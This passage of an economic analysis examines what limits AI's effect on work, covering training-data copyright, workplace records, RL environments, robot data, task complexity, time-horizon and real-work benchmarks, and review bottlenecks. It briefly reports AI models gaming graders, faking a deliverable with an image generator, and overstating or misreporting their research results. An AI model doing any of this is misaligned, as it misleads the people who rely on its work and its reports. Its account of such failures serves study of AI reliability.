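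Copyright could restrict the supply of text or only raise its price, depending on which rule wins. Under Alsup's rule, a developer can buy a second-hand book for a few dollars and scan it, so half a million books might cost tens of millions of dollars. Developers would pay far more if they needed a licence for everything. At $3,000 for a book of 100,000 tokens, or 3 cents a token, 15 trillion tokens would cost $450 billion. The $3,000 was compensation for piracy, but a book licence could cost that much, since the publisher HarperCollins reportedly sold three-year training licences for $5,000 a title. Most web pages would be far cheaper, but finding the owners of billions of them could be impossible, and developers would have to leave much of that text out.

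Owners can also refuse to sell. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined the instructions that websites give to programs that collect text. Within about a year, sites had closed off 5% of the text in one widely used collection, and 28% of the text from its most important and best-maintained sources. Collectors can ignore these instructions, which also can't remove copies that developers already have. They mainly affect new text, so they may do the most harm where up-to-date knowledge matters.

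A strict copyright rule in one country would not stop training everywhere. Japan has broadly allowed developers to analyse copyrighted works since 2019. But permissive laws and a large budget for licences would not give developers the private records that firms keep on their own computers.

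## Data from inside workplaces

A model can learn from public text how car insurance works in general, but not how one insurer settles its claims. Settling a claim for a damaged door, for example, might depend on facts that aren't on the internet: the insurer pays for up to 14 days of car hire, its database lists the driver twice under different addresses, and its best claims handler knows that one local garage overcharges for paint.

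### Records, tacit knowledge and feedback

Much of the information a model lacks is already in a firm's records, but those records may be scattered, wrong or private. For a car insurance claim, the policy may be in one system, the photographs in another and the garage's invoice in somebody's email. Using several systems also increases the chance of an error. If each of five systems is right about 95% of customers, and their errors are unrelated, all five are right about only 77% of customers.

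Tacit knowledge is what experienced workers know but have not written down. An insurance claims handler, for example, may know which garage overcharges. Workers could explain some of this knowledge in a minute if asked. The rest is harder to collect, because a handler may sense that a claim is dishonest without being able to explain why.

A model also needs feedback on whether a piece of work turned out well. An insurer knows what it paid on each claim, but it may never learn whether a claim it refused was honest. Firms often record something easier to measure instead, and a model trained on it can make serious mistakes. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted patients' future costs as a substitute for how ill they would be. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white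 patients, so the algorithm passed over many Black patients who needed help. A version that predicted a mixture of health and costs reduced this bias by 84%.

Reinforcement learning depends on feedback, which is scarce in many jobs. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) used a language model to rate how well AI could learn each of about 18,000 work tasks through reinforcement learning. The tasks came from O*NET, an American database of occupations. The model scored eight features of each task that can be done on a computer. Average scores were lowest for how easily someone can check the result and how much one case resembles the next. Insurance claims clerks ranked near the top of the occupations, with 70 points out of 100. These scores are a language model's estimates, although two other models ranked the occupations almost identically.

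### How much information businesses give Claude

Anthropic has published some of the most direct evidence on whether missing information limits business use of AI. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) studied a million exchanges from August 2025 between business customers' software and the company's model Claude. They matched each exchange to an O*NET task and calculated the average input and output length for each task. Tasks with 1% longer inputs had 0.38% longer outputs on average, so a task with ten times as much input as another had about 2.4 times as much output.

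Appel and colleagues use output length as a rough measure of complexity. For example, answering questions about a shop's goods takes a short output, while designing an experiment takes a long one. Customers pay for every token they send, so they have a reason to send only what the task requires. Appel and colleagues conclude that access to information may limit complex uses more than the model's ability does. They contrast rewriting part of a large program, where all the code is usually in one place, with planning how to sell to an important client, where much of the relevant knowledge is in the sales staff's heads.

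This is plausible, but the correlation cannot establish it. The figure of 0.38 comes from comparing different tasks, so the output for any one task might not change in the same way if a firm supplied more information. Some tasks, such as summarising contracts, naturally have long inputs and short outputs. Appel and colleagues also note that some models get worse at using information as the input grows longer, which would be a limit on the models' ability rather than their access to information. The sample also leaves out work that firms never gave to Claude, including any they kept back because they could not assemble the information.

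The figure describes how output length changes with input length, so it also doesn't show how much more input a complex task needs. The reverse relationship depends in part on how closely the two lengths are correlated. Doubling the output goes with more than double the input only if input length accounts for over 38% of the variation in output length, with both measured in logarithms. A better test would give one model the same jobs with and without the firm's records.

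### Buying the missing data

AI developers pay experts to create training material that public text does not contain. An accountant, for example, might write a realistic bookkeeping task and rules for grading the result. Programmers build a simulated workplace, called an environment, with copies of the software and files the task requires. Developers then train the model on the task in this environment, using reinforcement learning.

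Barber and Denain asked 18 people in this industry about prices and problems, for Epoch AI.

| What the developer pays for | Typical cost |
|---|---|
| One training task | $200 to $2,000 |
| An unusually complex software task | Up to $20,000 |
| A copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| A faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Computing power to train on one task | About $2,400 |

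The last figure comes from Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, which assumes that a model makes 64 attempts at a task, each attempt uses 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, and the developer reuses the task in five training runs. Mechanize sells expensive tasks, so it has an interest in this argument, but the arithmetic shows why a developer might pay more for a task that works.

The industry is growing quickly. More than 35 companies sell environments, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. Mercor, which hires experts to write and grade tasks, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70% from a year earlier, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. About 91%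 of that came from AI developers, and Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to the experts.

High-quality data is harder to buy than large amounts of data. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that finding experts was fairly easy but that managing them and checking their work was the main bottleneck. Models also learn to get high grades without doing the job, for instance by looking up the solution in a later version of the same code. Closing such loopholes takes many rounds of testing.

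Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to teaching a model how occupations work in general. O*NET lists about 10,000 non-physical tasks. Writing 100 practice tasks for each, at $200 to $2,000 apiece, would cost between $200 million and $2 billion, which a developer could spread over all its customers. But Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), points out in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that an agent also has to know how a specific company does the task. Practice material for one company is little use to others, so that company has to pay the whole cost. Fifty practice tasks at $1,000 each would cost $50,000, a small sum for a bank but a large one for a garage with six employees.

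Developers can also record people at work. In April 2026 Meta announced that it would log its employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks because its models needed "real examples" of how people use computers (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). A petition against the programme gathered more than 1,500 signatures, and Meta then let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. In June it paused the whole programme after sensitive data became visible across the company (Washenko, 2026, *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*). Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) describes the programme as suspended in September. Even a complete recording would miss some tacit knowledge, such as the suspicion that led a claims handler to press a particular button.

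### Skills that carry over to other work

Developers would need far less practice material if skills learned on some jobs carried over to others. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, trained an open-weight model on 363 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research. Its success rate on new tasks of the same kind rose from 10% to 27.5%. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of fixing real software, it rose from 20.5% to 26.3%, although none of the training tasks involved programming. The trained model also ran formal tests on its code in 73% of attempts, up from 38%, which suggests it had learned to check its work in general.

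The experiment used one model and one training run. Its authors work for Surge AI, which sells training data. They began by training the model on 3,000 successful attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6, so some of the improvement may have come from imitating Kimi K2.6 rather than from practising office work.

Other experiments found that skills carry over, at least between kinds of computer work. In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026), Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, also at Surge AI, trained a model on 1,000 customer-support tasks at a simulated seller of computer parts. The model's success rate on new tasks at the same company rose from 25.4% to 36.8%, and its scores on three outside tests rose by 4.5 to 7.4 points. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports gains of 4.7 to 20.0 points on six outside coding tests, after training that included 700 tasks with graders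 written by experts. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026), a model that practised four kinds of command-line work did as well overall as one that practised all eight.

AI can also produce some of the practice material. According to *Rufus-Air* (2026), training on about 2,000 tasks in synthetic environments raised a model's scores on two tests of tool use by 7.8 and 9.8 points. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) used a language model to simulate office software, and on tasks involving three applications, training with the simulation worked better than training with the real software. *CrossEnv* (2026) found that training on synthetic jobs of up to 14 steps also improved two models' performance on jobs of 24 to 28 steps, though a third, smaller model got worse at these longer jobs late in training.

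*The Training Grounds* (2026) cites a system that writes synthetic environments for about $4 each, but warns that agents trained only in clean, predictable settings fail in real use. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees complained that many website copies made with AI are too buggy to be useful.

These results make it less likely that developers will need separate training data for every occupation. But a model doesn't learn one office's prices, customers or exceptions by practicing in another.

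### Robots

Data is scarcest for physical work, because hardly anyone has recorded it in a form that a robot can learn from. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink classed 43.9% of O*NET tasks as needing a body, including nearly everything that dishwashers, stonemasons and cleaners do. This figure is a share of listed tasks, not of working hours.

Robot datasets are tiny compared with text datasets. In 2024, the American company Physical Intelligence trained its first general robot model on about 10,000 hours of robot data. In November 2025, another American company, Generalist, announced a model trained on 270,000 hours. Meta's Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 750 million hours to read them, nearly 3,000 times the length of Generalist's recordings. The comparison is crude because an hour of video contains far more raw data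 than an hour of reading, though much of the video data is repetitive.

Companies also have to record robot data in real time. Ten thousand robots working 20 hours a day would need about ten years to produce 750 million hours. Robots may need far less, because they can also learn from simulations and from videos of people. But developers cannot download the missing recordings the way language-model developers downloaded text, so the lack of data is likely to delay AI's effect on physical work for longer than its effect on office work.

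### Poor records and failed projects

Consultants often blame poor data for the failure of AI projects. In February 2025 the research and advisory firm Gartner predicted that, through 2026, organisations would abandon 60% of AI projects that lacked suitable data. This was a forecast, and Gartner sells advice on the problem. Even a reliable count of abandoned projects would be hard to interpret, because firms expect many cheap experiments to fail and may blame their data when the real problem was that nobody needed the project.

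Tests of particular systems are more informative. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan evaluated a tool from Epic, a large supplier of hospital software, that warns doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers measured 0.63 at the Michigan hospital, and found that the tool missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. The lower accuracy could be due to differences in the data, or to the researchers defining sepsis differently from Epic.

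Mehta and colleagues deliberately put conflicting dates and incomplete records into their simulated company. The models they tested date from early 2026 or before, and the best completed only 30.8% of the tasks. However, they did not test the same models on a clean version of the records, so it is unclear how many of the failures these flaws caused. Measuring the effect of bad data would require that comparison, preferably at real firms.

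### Agents that find and create their own data

A capable agent may be able to solve many of these problems itself. It could search an insurer's folders, notice that two records describe the same driver, and email the claims handler to ask about the garage. The insurer would not have to clean all its records in advance, because the agent could fix the few that each claim needed.

Weaker models were poor at checking that they had all the relevant records. In Mehta and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to find all of November's orders for a product, using a search tool that returned at most ten results at a time. It received ten, going back only to 18 November, and treated them as the full list. Training can help. In one of Ritchie and colleagues' library tasks, the untrained model worked from a partial list of 44 history books, while the trained model first checked that it had the whole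 catalogue of 347 entries. Both experiments took place in simulated offices where the agent had permission to use the records. At a real firm, privacy rules or a rival department may block access. Foody suggests that firms that want to keep control of their data train an open model of their own, at a fraction of what a leading developer spends.

AI can also learn tacit knowledge from examples, without anyone having to put it into words. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support workers, some of whom had an AI assistant trained on past conversations. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and the least experienced gained most. The economists suggest that the assistant passed on the best workers' habits. This was possible because the company had a written record of every conversation and knew how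 each one ended. Companies don't have this information for most meetings, site visits or phone calls.

AI tools can also generate the missing feedback as people use them. The coding tool Cursor suggests the next piece of code, and the programmer accepts or ignores it. In September 2025 the company reported that training on these reactions had produced a model that made 21% fewer suggestions, but programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

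Programmers get feedback within seconds, but an insurer may wait years to find out whether it priced a policy well. Some decisions prevent feedback altogether. If a bank follows a model's advice and refuses a loan, it never finds out whether the customer would have repaid. To learn that, the bank would have to lend to some of the people the model rejects and accept the losses.

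## Long, unclear and open-ended tasks

An AI system with every record it needs can still fail because the job is complex. Complexity covers at least six things, which people can measure separately. Suppose an insurer asks an AI agent to settle the claim for a shop that burned down.

| Part of complexity | In the shop's claim | A way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | A skilled claims handler needs 60 hours | Human working time |
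| Dependent steps | The offer relies on the value of the lost stock, which relies on the floor plan | Number of steps that must all be right |
| Unclear goal | "Settle it fairly" could mean a quick offer or a hard bargain | How much experts differ when given the same brief |
| Missing context | The owner has quarrelled with the insurer before | Success with and without background information |
| Changing surroundings | The builder goes bankrupt halfway through | How often facts or instructions change during the work |
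| Results that are hard to check | Nobody knows whether a better settlement was possible | How often independent judges agree |

Length, unclear goals and open-endedness don't always occur together. A tax calculation can have hundreds of dependent steps, yet its goal is clear and an accountant can check the answer. An advertising slogan may take only an hour to write, but its quality is hard to judge.

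### Easy-to-learn and hard-to-learn tasks

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Daron Acemoglu (2024) calls a task easy to learn if there is a reliable measure of success and a simple link between the worker's actions and the outcome. Boiling an egg meets both conditions, since the result depends mostly on the cooking time and anyone can see whether the yolk is runny. Diagnosing a persistent cough meets neither, because dozens of illnesses could explain it and a patient who gets better after treatment might have recovered anyway.

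Acemoglu argues that hard tasks lack a measure of success that AI can practise against, so it must learn from people's decisions and will do about as well as an average person. He therefore assumes smaller savings on these tasks, which lowers his estimate of AI's effect on growth.

Reinforcement learning has since shown that a clear measure of success matters more than a simple link between action and outcome. AI has become extremely good at mathematical proofs because a computer can check every line, even though the path from first idea to finished proof is complicated. Acemoglu's argument is stronger for the cough example, where there is no such measure. Even there, the difficulty is partly a lack of records, and a hospital that followed up every patient with a cough for a year would make the task easier for AI to learn.

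### How small errors add up

If a job has n steps and an agent gets each one right with probability p, it gets the whole job right with probability p^n. An agent that is right 99% of the time on each step therefore completes a 100-step job correctly 37% of the time, and one that is right 99.9% of the time does so about 90% of the time. To complete 99% of such jobs correctly, an agent could make only about one mistake in 10,000 steps.

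This assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects them. If it notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, only one step in 1,000 stays wrong, and its success rate rises from 37% to 90%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a system with this kind of checking. One agent does the work, a second reviews it as a demanding client would, and the first revises it until the second is satisfied or the money runs out. The researchers added the second agent because the first tended to overrate its own work, and they report that this improved the results.

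Errors also do less damage when they are concentrated in a few jobs. In 100 jobs of 100 steps each, an agent that gets 99% of steps right makes about 100 mistakes. Mistakes spread at random would spoil about 63 jobs, but if they all came from misreading the instructions for ten jobs, the other 90 would succeed.

### What time horizons measure

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. METR pays skilled people to do most of its tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts its success rate from the task's length. The model usually works several times faster than a person on tasks it completes.

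In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord noticed that METR's early data roughly fitted a constant failure rate, as if an agent ran the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of the task. If h is the 50% time horizon and t is the length of a task, then:

success rate = 2^(−t/h)

A model with a 16-hour time horizon would complete half of all 16-hour tasks and a quarter of all 32-hour tasks. It would reach 80% success only on tasks of up to about 5 hours, and 99% on tasks of up to about 14 minutes.

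Newer data fit a constant failure rate less well. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR estimated in May 2026 that the best public models had a time horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success and 1.5 hours at 80%. The first figure is eight times the second, but a constant failure rate would make it only about three times as large. For a model with a 50% time horizon of 16 hours, the table compares Ord's formula with a METR-style curve drawn to match this eightfold gap.

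| Prediction | Constant failure rate | Curve with an eightfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| Longest task at 80% success | 5 hours | 2 hours |
| Longest task at 99% success | 14 minutes | 1 minute |
| Success rate on 64-hour tasks | 6% | 28% |

The second curve predicts more success on very long tasks, which makes sense if agents correct their mistakes as they go. It also predicts more failure on short ones, probably because there are some kinds of task a model can't do, however short they are. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been a coin toss, six attempts would all have had the same result on only about 3% of the tasks.

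The one-minute figure is an extrapolation. METR does not estimate time horizons at 99%, because that would take many more tasks, most of them very short. But even the eightfold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is large enough to cause a long delay. The blog emptysqua.re reports that time horizons have doubled about every seven months, from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to around 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. At that pace, the three doublings needed to close the gap take 21 months, so a model that succeeds at tasks of a given length 80% of the time arrives 21 months after one that succeeds 50% of the time. If the trend continues, models would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks between 2027 and 2031.

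METR's tasks are becoming too easy to test how well the newest models handle long tasks. METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable, and METR (2026) says that even its enlarged collection has relatively few tasks that the newest models cannot do. Some of the recorded successes are also not genuine. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of passing runs on tasks longer than eight hours.

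The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. The instructions define success exactly, and a program can score the result. The tasks require hardly any background knowledge, so a "two-hour task" is one that would take a new employee two hours, and perhaps take someone who knows the project much less. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

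AI may still become able to do messy work. Kwa and colleagues, who introduced time horizons in a 2025 paper, rated tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as surroundings that change during the work. They found that models had improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones. If that continues, messiness will delay AI's ability to do such work but not prevent it. However, even the messiest tasks they rated were simple compared with the claim for the burned shop.

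### Tests on real work

GDPval, a test that OpenAI introduced in September 2025, uses tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks, and others compared the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. At launch, the best model matched or beat the expert on just under half the tasks.

Mercor reports that five more recent models scored between 78.6% and 86.0% on the public tasks, but between 57.8% and 65.3% on new tasks that it kept private. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came last of the five on the public tasks and first on the private ones. Harder tasks would lower all the scores but would not by themselves reverse the order, so some of the models had probably trained on the public tasks or very similar ones. The drop of 13 to 27 points is hard to dismiss, even though Mercor sells training tasks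 and has an interest in showing that public tests are inadequate.

Fable 5 did far worse on complete freelance projects. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects from 358 freelancers on the website Upwork. In one, the client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. In another, the freelancer has to animate a one-minute advertisement for a tree-care company from only a voice recording. Half of the projects took a professional more than 11.5 hours. Three people compare the AI's work with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

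| Date | Best agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November figure comes from Anthropic's launch comparisons, which *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8% in the same comparison.

The Center for AI Safety, which runs the index with Scale, found in July that AI success rates did not fall as projects took humans longer. Models finished some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music and playtesting a game, which can be quick for a skilled person. Therefore, neither Ord's formula nor METR's curve works for this mixture of jobs. When the index began, the most common problem was poor quality, which affected 45.6% of failed projects, while 35.7% had missing or unfinished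 parts.

Judging the projects is difficult too. The Center built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human judges about how often earlier models succeeded. The AI judge then passed 17.9% of the work by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while people passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to produce a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom from its own 3D model. The 3D model was crude and malformed, so GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator instead. A judge can discover this only by opening the 3D file in the right software, which is one of the things AI agents are worst at. Training AI with a judge that misses such fakes would be dangerous, because reinforcement learning could reward more convincing ones.

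Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, including designing graphics and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgement. When Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic from examples of Epoch's style, it included far too much information.

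Although the work met 65% of the requirements, Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a test of 122 long professional tasks, shows a similar gap. The leading model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, averaged 77.4% but passed only 45.9% of the tasks. Partly finished work can still be useful, but someone has to find and correct the mistakes first.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch tested six models again in November, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and that none met its standard for employees. This verdict is a little harsher than it seems, because Epoch had removed a basic chart-drawing task before publishing the October results. It did so because Fable 5.1 could usually do the task in one try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. If researchers drop each task that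 AI masters, AI will keep failing the test even as it does more of the work.

Most of these tests keep the instructions fixed from start to finish. ORGWorld instead simulates nine-hour workdays in which an agent's responsibilities change and it has to follow the organisation's rules. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the workdays, but 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. So as of December 2026, only a very few models can cope with this kind of change.

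### Open-ended research

A researcher has to choose what to try, decide whether a surprising result is real, and know when to give up. Epoch tested this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) by asking two models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human-designed one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models did better but still fell short of the human method, even though they already knew of it.

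In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two questions from unpublished research. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. The study covered only two questions and one training method, and stronger models have appeared since. Still, Hong and colleagues describe a somewhat similar failure, in which GPT-6 Astra's programming worked but it misinterpreted the results. It ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities, not as a possible fault in its own set-up.

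AI has done far better in mathematics. In October OpenAI published solutions or progress on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given to an unreleased model, mostly with a single prompt. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that its new models took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check.

OpenAI's model made progress on only about 9% of its mathematics problems. This was a success in mathematics, where a failed proof does little harm and a computer can often identify correct ones, but the same rate would be very poor for a claims handler. About 45% of OpenAI's papers included proofs that a computer could check. The others can still contain undetected errors, and OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day because of a wrong sign.

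The difficulty of checking ideas better explains the failures in AI research than open-endedness alone or the lack of a measure. Mathematics is also open-ended, at least when nobody knows which approach will work, and Epoch could measure each training method's gain. But a computer can check many proofs in seconds, so a model can try thousands of ideas, while testing a training method means running an experiment that takes time and money and may give a misleading result. Most business decisions are even slower and more expensive to check.

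AI can speed up research even when it can't do it alone, and its help was probably one reason Anthropic's development accelerated so much in 2026.

### How fast AI is overcoming complexity

The Remote Labor Index allows a rough forecast based on the odds of success (accepted projects for each rejected one), which, unlike the automation rate, can grow without limit. These odds rose about 27-fold in a year, from 0.026 to 0.70. If they kept growing at that pace, the automation rate would reach 90% in about ten months and 99% in about a year and a half.

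This could easily be too optimistic. The projects that AI still fails may need abilities that improve slowly, such as an ear for music, and the November set-up may have differed from the one in July. But progress on the index would have to slow a great deal for this kind of work to hold AI back for decades. AI earlier failed tasks set by Epoch's Anson Ho, who expected it to manage them by the end of the decade.

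Higher average scores may not make AI correspondingly easier to rely on. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, compares a model's knowledge to a bridge whose pillars are the questions it can answer correctly. If the gaps alternate between 2 and 8 metres, the average gap is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance over the 8-metre gaps, so the average gap weighted by distance is 6.8 metres. If only gaps of up to 6 metres are safe, the 5-metre average wrongly suggests that the bridge is safe to cross.

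Doubling the number of pillars halves every gap, so the bridge becomes safer but stays just as uneven. A user who knows where the long gaps are can benefit much sooner by giving AI only the work it does reliably. GPT-5's results on METR's tasks suggest this is often possible, since it largely failed on the same tasks each time. An insurer could find out within weeks that an agent values stock well but misreads floor plans. It would have to retest with each new model, though, and Gans finds that learning where a model is reliable can be slow when tasks vary in many ways.

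The forecasts also cover only work that someone has turned into a test. The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that require direct contact with a client or take a long time to evaluate, such as improving a website's search ranking. It draws on only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. Managing a team or rebuilding a supplier's trust would be even harder to test, because the result may take years to appear and depends on what other people do. Nobody has tracked AI's scores on such work over time, so it could stay difficult for AI far longer than the trends in coding and freelance design suggest.

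## Why faster tasks do not always mean more output

A task that AI does well is usually only one part of a job, so a firm's output may increase much less than the speed of that task. Checking the work can take longer than producing it, the next stage may be unable to handle more, or the organisation may run on a timetable that suits the old speed.

Suppose an analyst needs 60 minutes to write a report by hand. AI drafts it in seconds, but the analyst has to check the draft and rewrite it by hand if it is wrong. If AI is right 70% of the time and a check takes 20 minutes, the average report takes 20 + 0.3 × 60, or 38 minutes. If a check takes 45 minutes, the average is 63 minutes, so AI makes the analyst slower. AI saves time only if a check takes less than 42 minutes, which is the success rate (70%) multiplied by the time needed to write the report by hand (60 minutes).

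A delay at the next stage can even leave customers worse off. Suppose an insurer's staff used to value 20 claims a day and now value 40 with AI, but the manager who approves the claims can handle only 25. The insurer settles 25% more claims, but the queue for approval grows by 15 a day. After 20 working days, 300 claims are waiting, and a new one has to wait 12 working days. The delay is the same whether the law or the insurer requires the approval.

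A fixed timetable can also limit the gains from faster work. A clothing company whose designers finish a collection in two weeks instead of ten gains little if shops still order twice a year. To use the extra speed, it would have to change its contracts with shops and factories and the way it sets budgets. *AI and jobs* (Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies of AI's effect on productivity and found gains of about 20–60% in controlled trials but 15–30% in field experiments. It also found that traditional companies often change little about how they work, even when individual workers become more productive.

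### One bad step can spoil the product

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer described an extreme way in which tasks can depend on each other. His O-ring theory takes its name from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, applies it to ordinary jobs, such as that of a cook, who can't follow just most of a recipe. In the theory, the qualities of the tasks multiply:

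value of the product = value if perfect × q₁ × q₂ × ... × qₙ

Each q is the quality of one task, from 0 to 1. This model is about how well each task is done, whereas the task model of weak links is about how much of each task gets done.

Because the qualities multiply, better work on some tasks makes good work on the others more valuable. Suppose all tasks but one have a combined quality of 0.6, found by multiplying their individual qualities. Raising the last task from 0.8 to 0.9 then adds 6% of the product's full value. If AI raises the combined quality of the other tasks to 0.9, the same improvement adds 9%, so a worker who does the last task well is worth more. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) show in *O-Ring Automation* that partial automation can raise workers' pay for this reason.

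Gans and Goldfarb also point out that automation gives workers more time for the tasks they keep. Suppose a worker does four tasks at a quality of 0.9 each, which gives 66% of full value. AI takes over two of them at a quality of only 0.85, and the worker uses the time saved to raise the other two to 0.97. The result is 68%, so AI was worth using even though it did those tasks slightly worse than the worker. They conclude that measures which add up a job's exposure to AI task by task overstate how many workers AI will displace.

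The order of the tasks also matters. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps. When AI does several steps in a row, a person checks only the last result. Suppose a job has eight 30-minute steps, AI can do four of them, and a check takes 20 minutes. By hand, the job takes 240 minutes.

| Where the four AI steps fall | AI always right | AI right 90% of the time on each step |
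|---|---|---|
| Next to each other | 140 minutes | 150 minutes |
| Between human steps | 200 minutes | 209 minutes |

The last column assumes that checks catch every error and that AI then tries again. AI gets a chain of four steps right only 66% of the time, so the person checks the chain about one and a half times on average. This is still much quicker than checking the four steps separately.

It can therefore make sense to give AI a step that a person does better, if doing it by hand would interrupt a chain of AI steps. Demirer, Horton and colleagues found some support for this model in records of business processes and lists of occupational tasks. AI was more likely to do a step when it also did the neighbouring ones, and it did less of the work where the steps it could do were scattered. Practitioners had documented the order of steps in the business processes, but a language model put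 the occupational tasks in order.

### More code, with less human review

Software is the best place to look for these effects because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double engineers' productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the shared code.

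*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer made 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise.

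AI may not have caused the whole increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month. They estimate that using AI multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the doubling occurred across all developers at the same time, and better models or AI reviewers might explain some of it. The company also paid for unlimited AI use and had many new projects. In code collections created since 2022, adopting AI raised output by 44%, compared with a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones.

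Review could easily have stopped the doubling. The number of pull requests at the company rose 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The company coped mainly by handing review to AI. The share of pull requests that another person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Because the total also tripled, the number of pull requests that no other person had reviewed rose about ninefold.

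The steady revert rate suggests that few of these changes failed badly soon after release. It would not reflect working code that nobody at the company understands, which could slow every later change. A software company is also free to relax its reviews, while a hospital or an aircraft maker may not be.

Evidence from other projects is mixed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that AI agents' pull requests merged faster on average than people's, though four of the five agents' pull requests drew more comments. But people may give agents the easier jobs. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging.

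### From code to finished software

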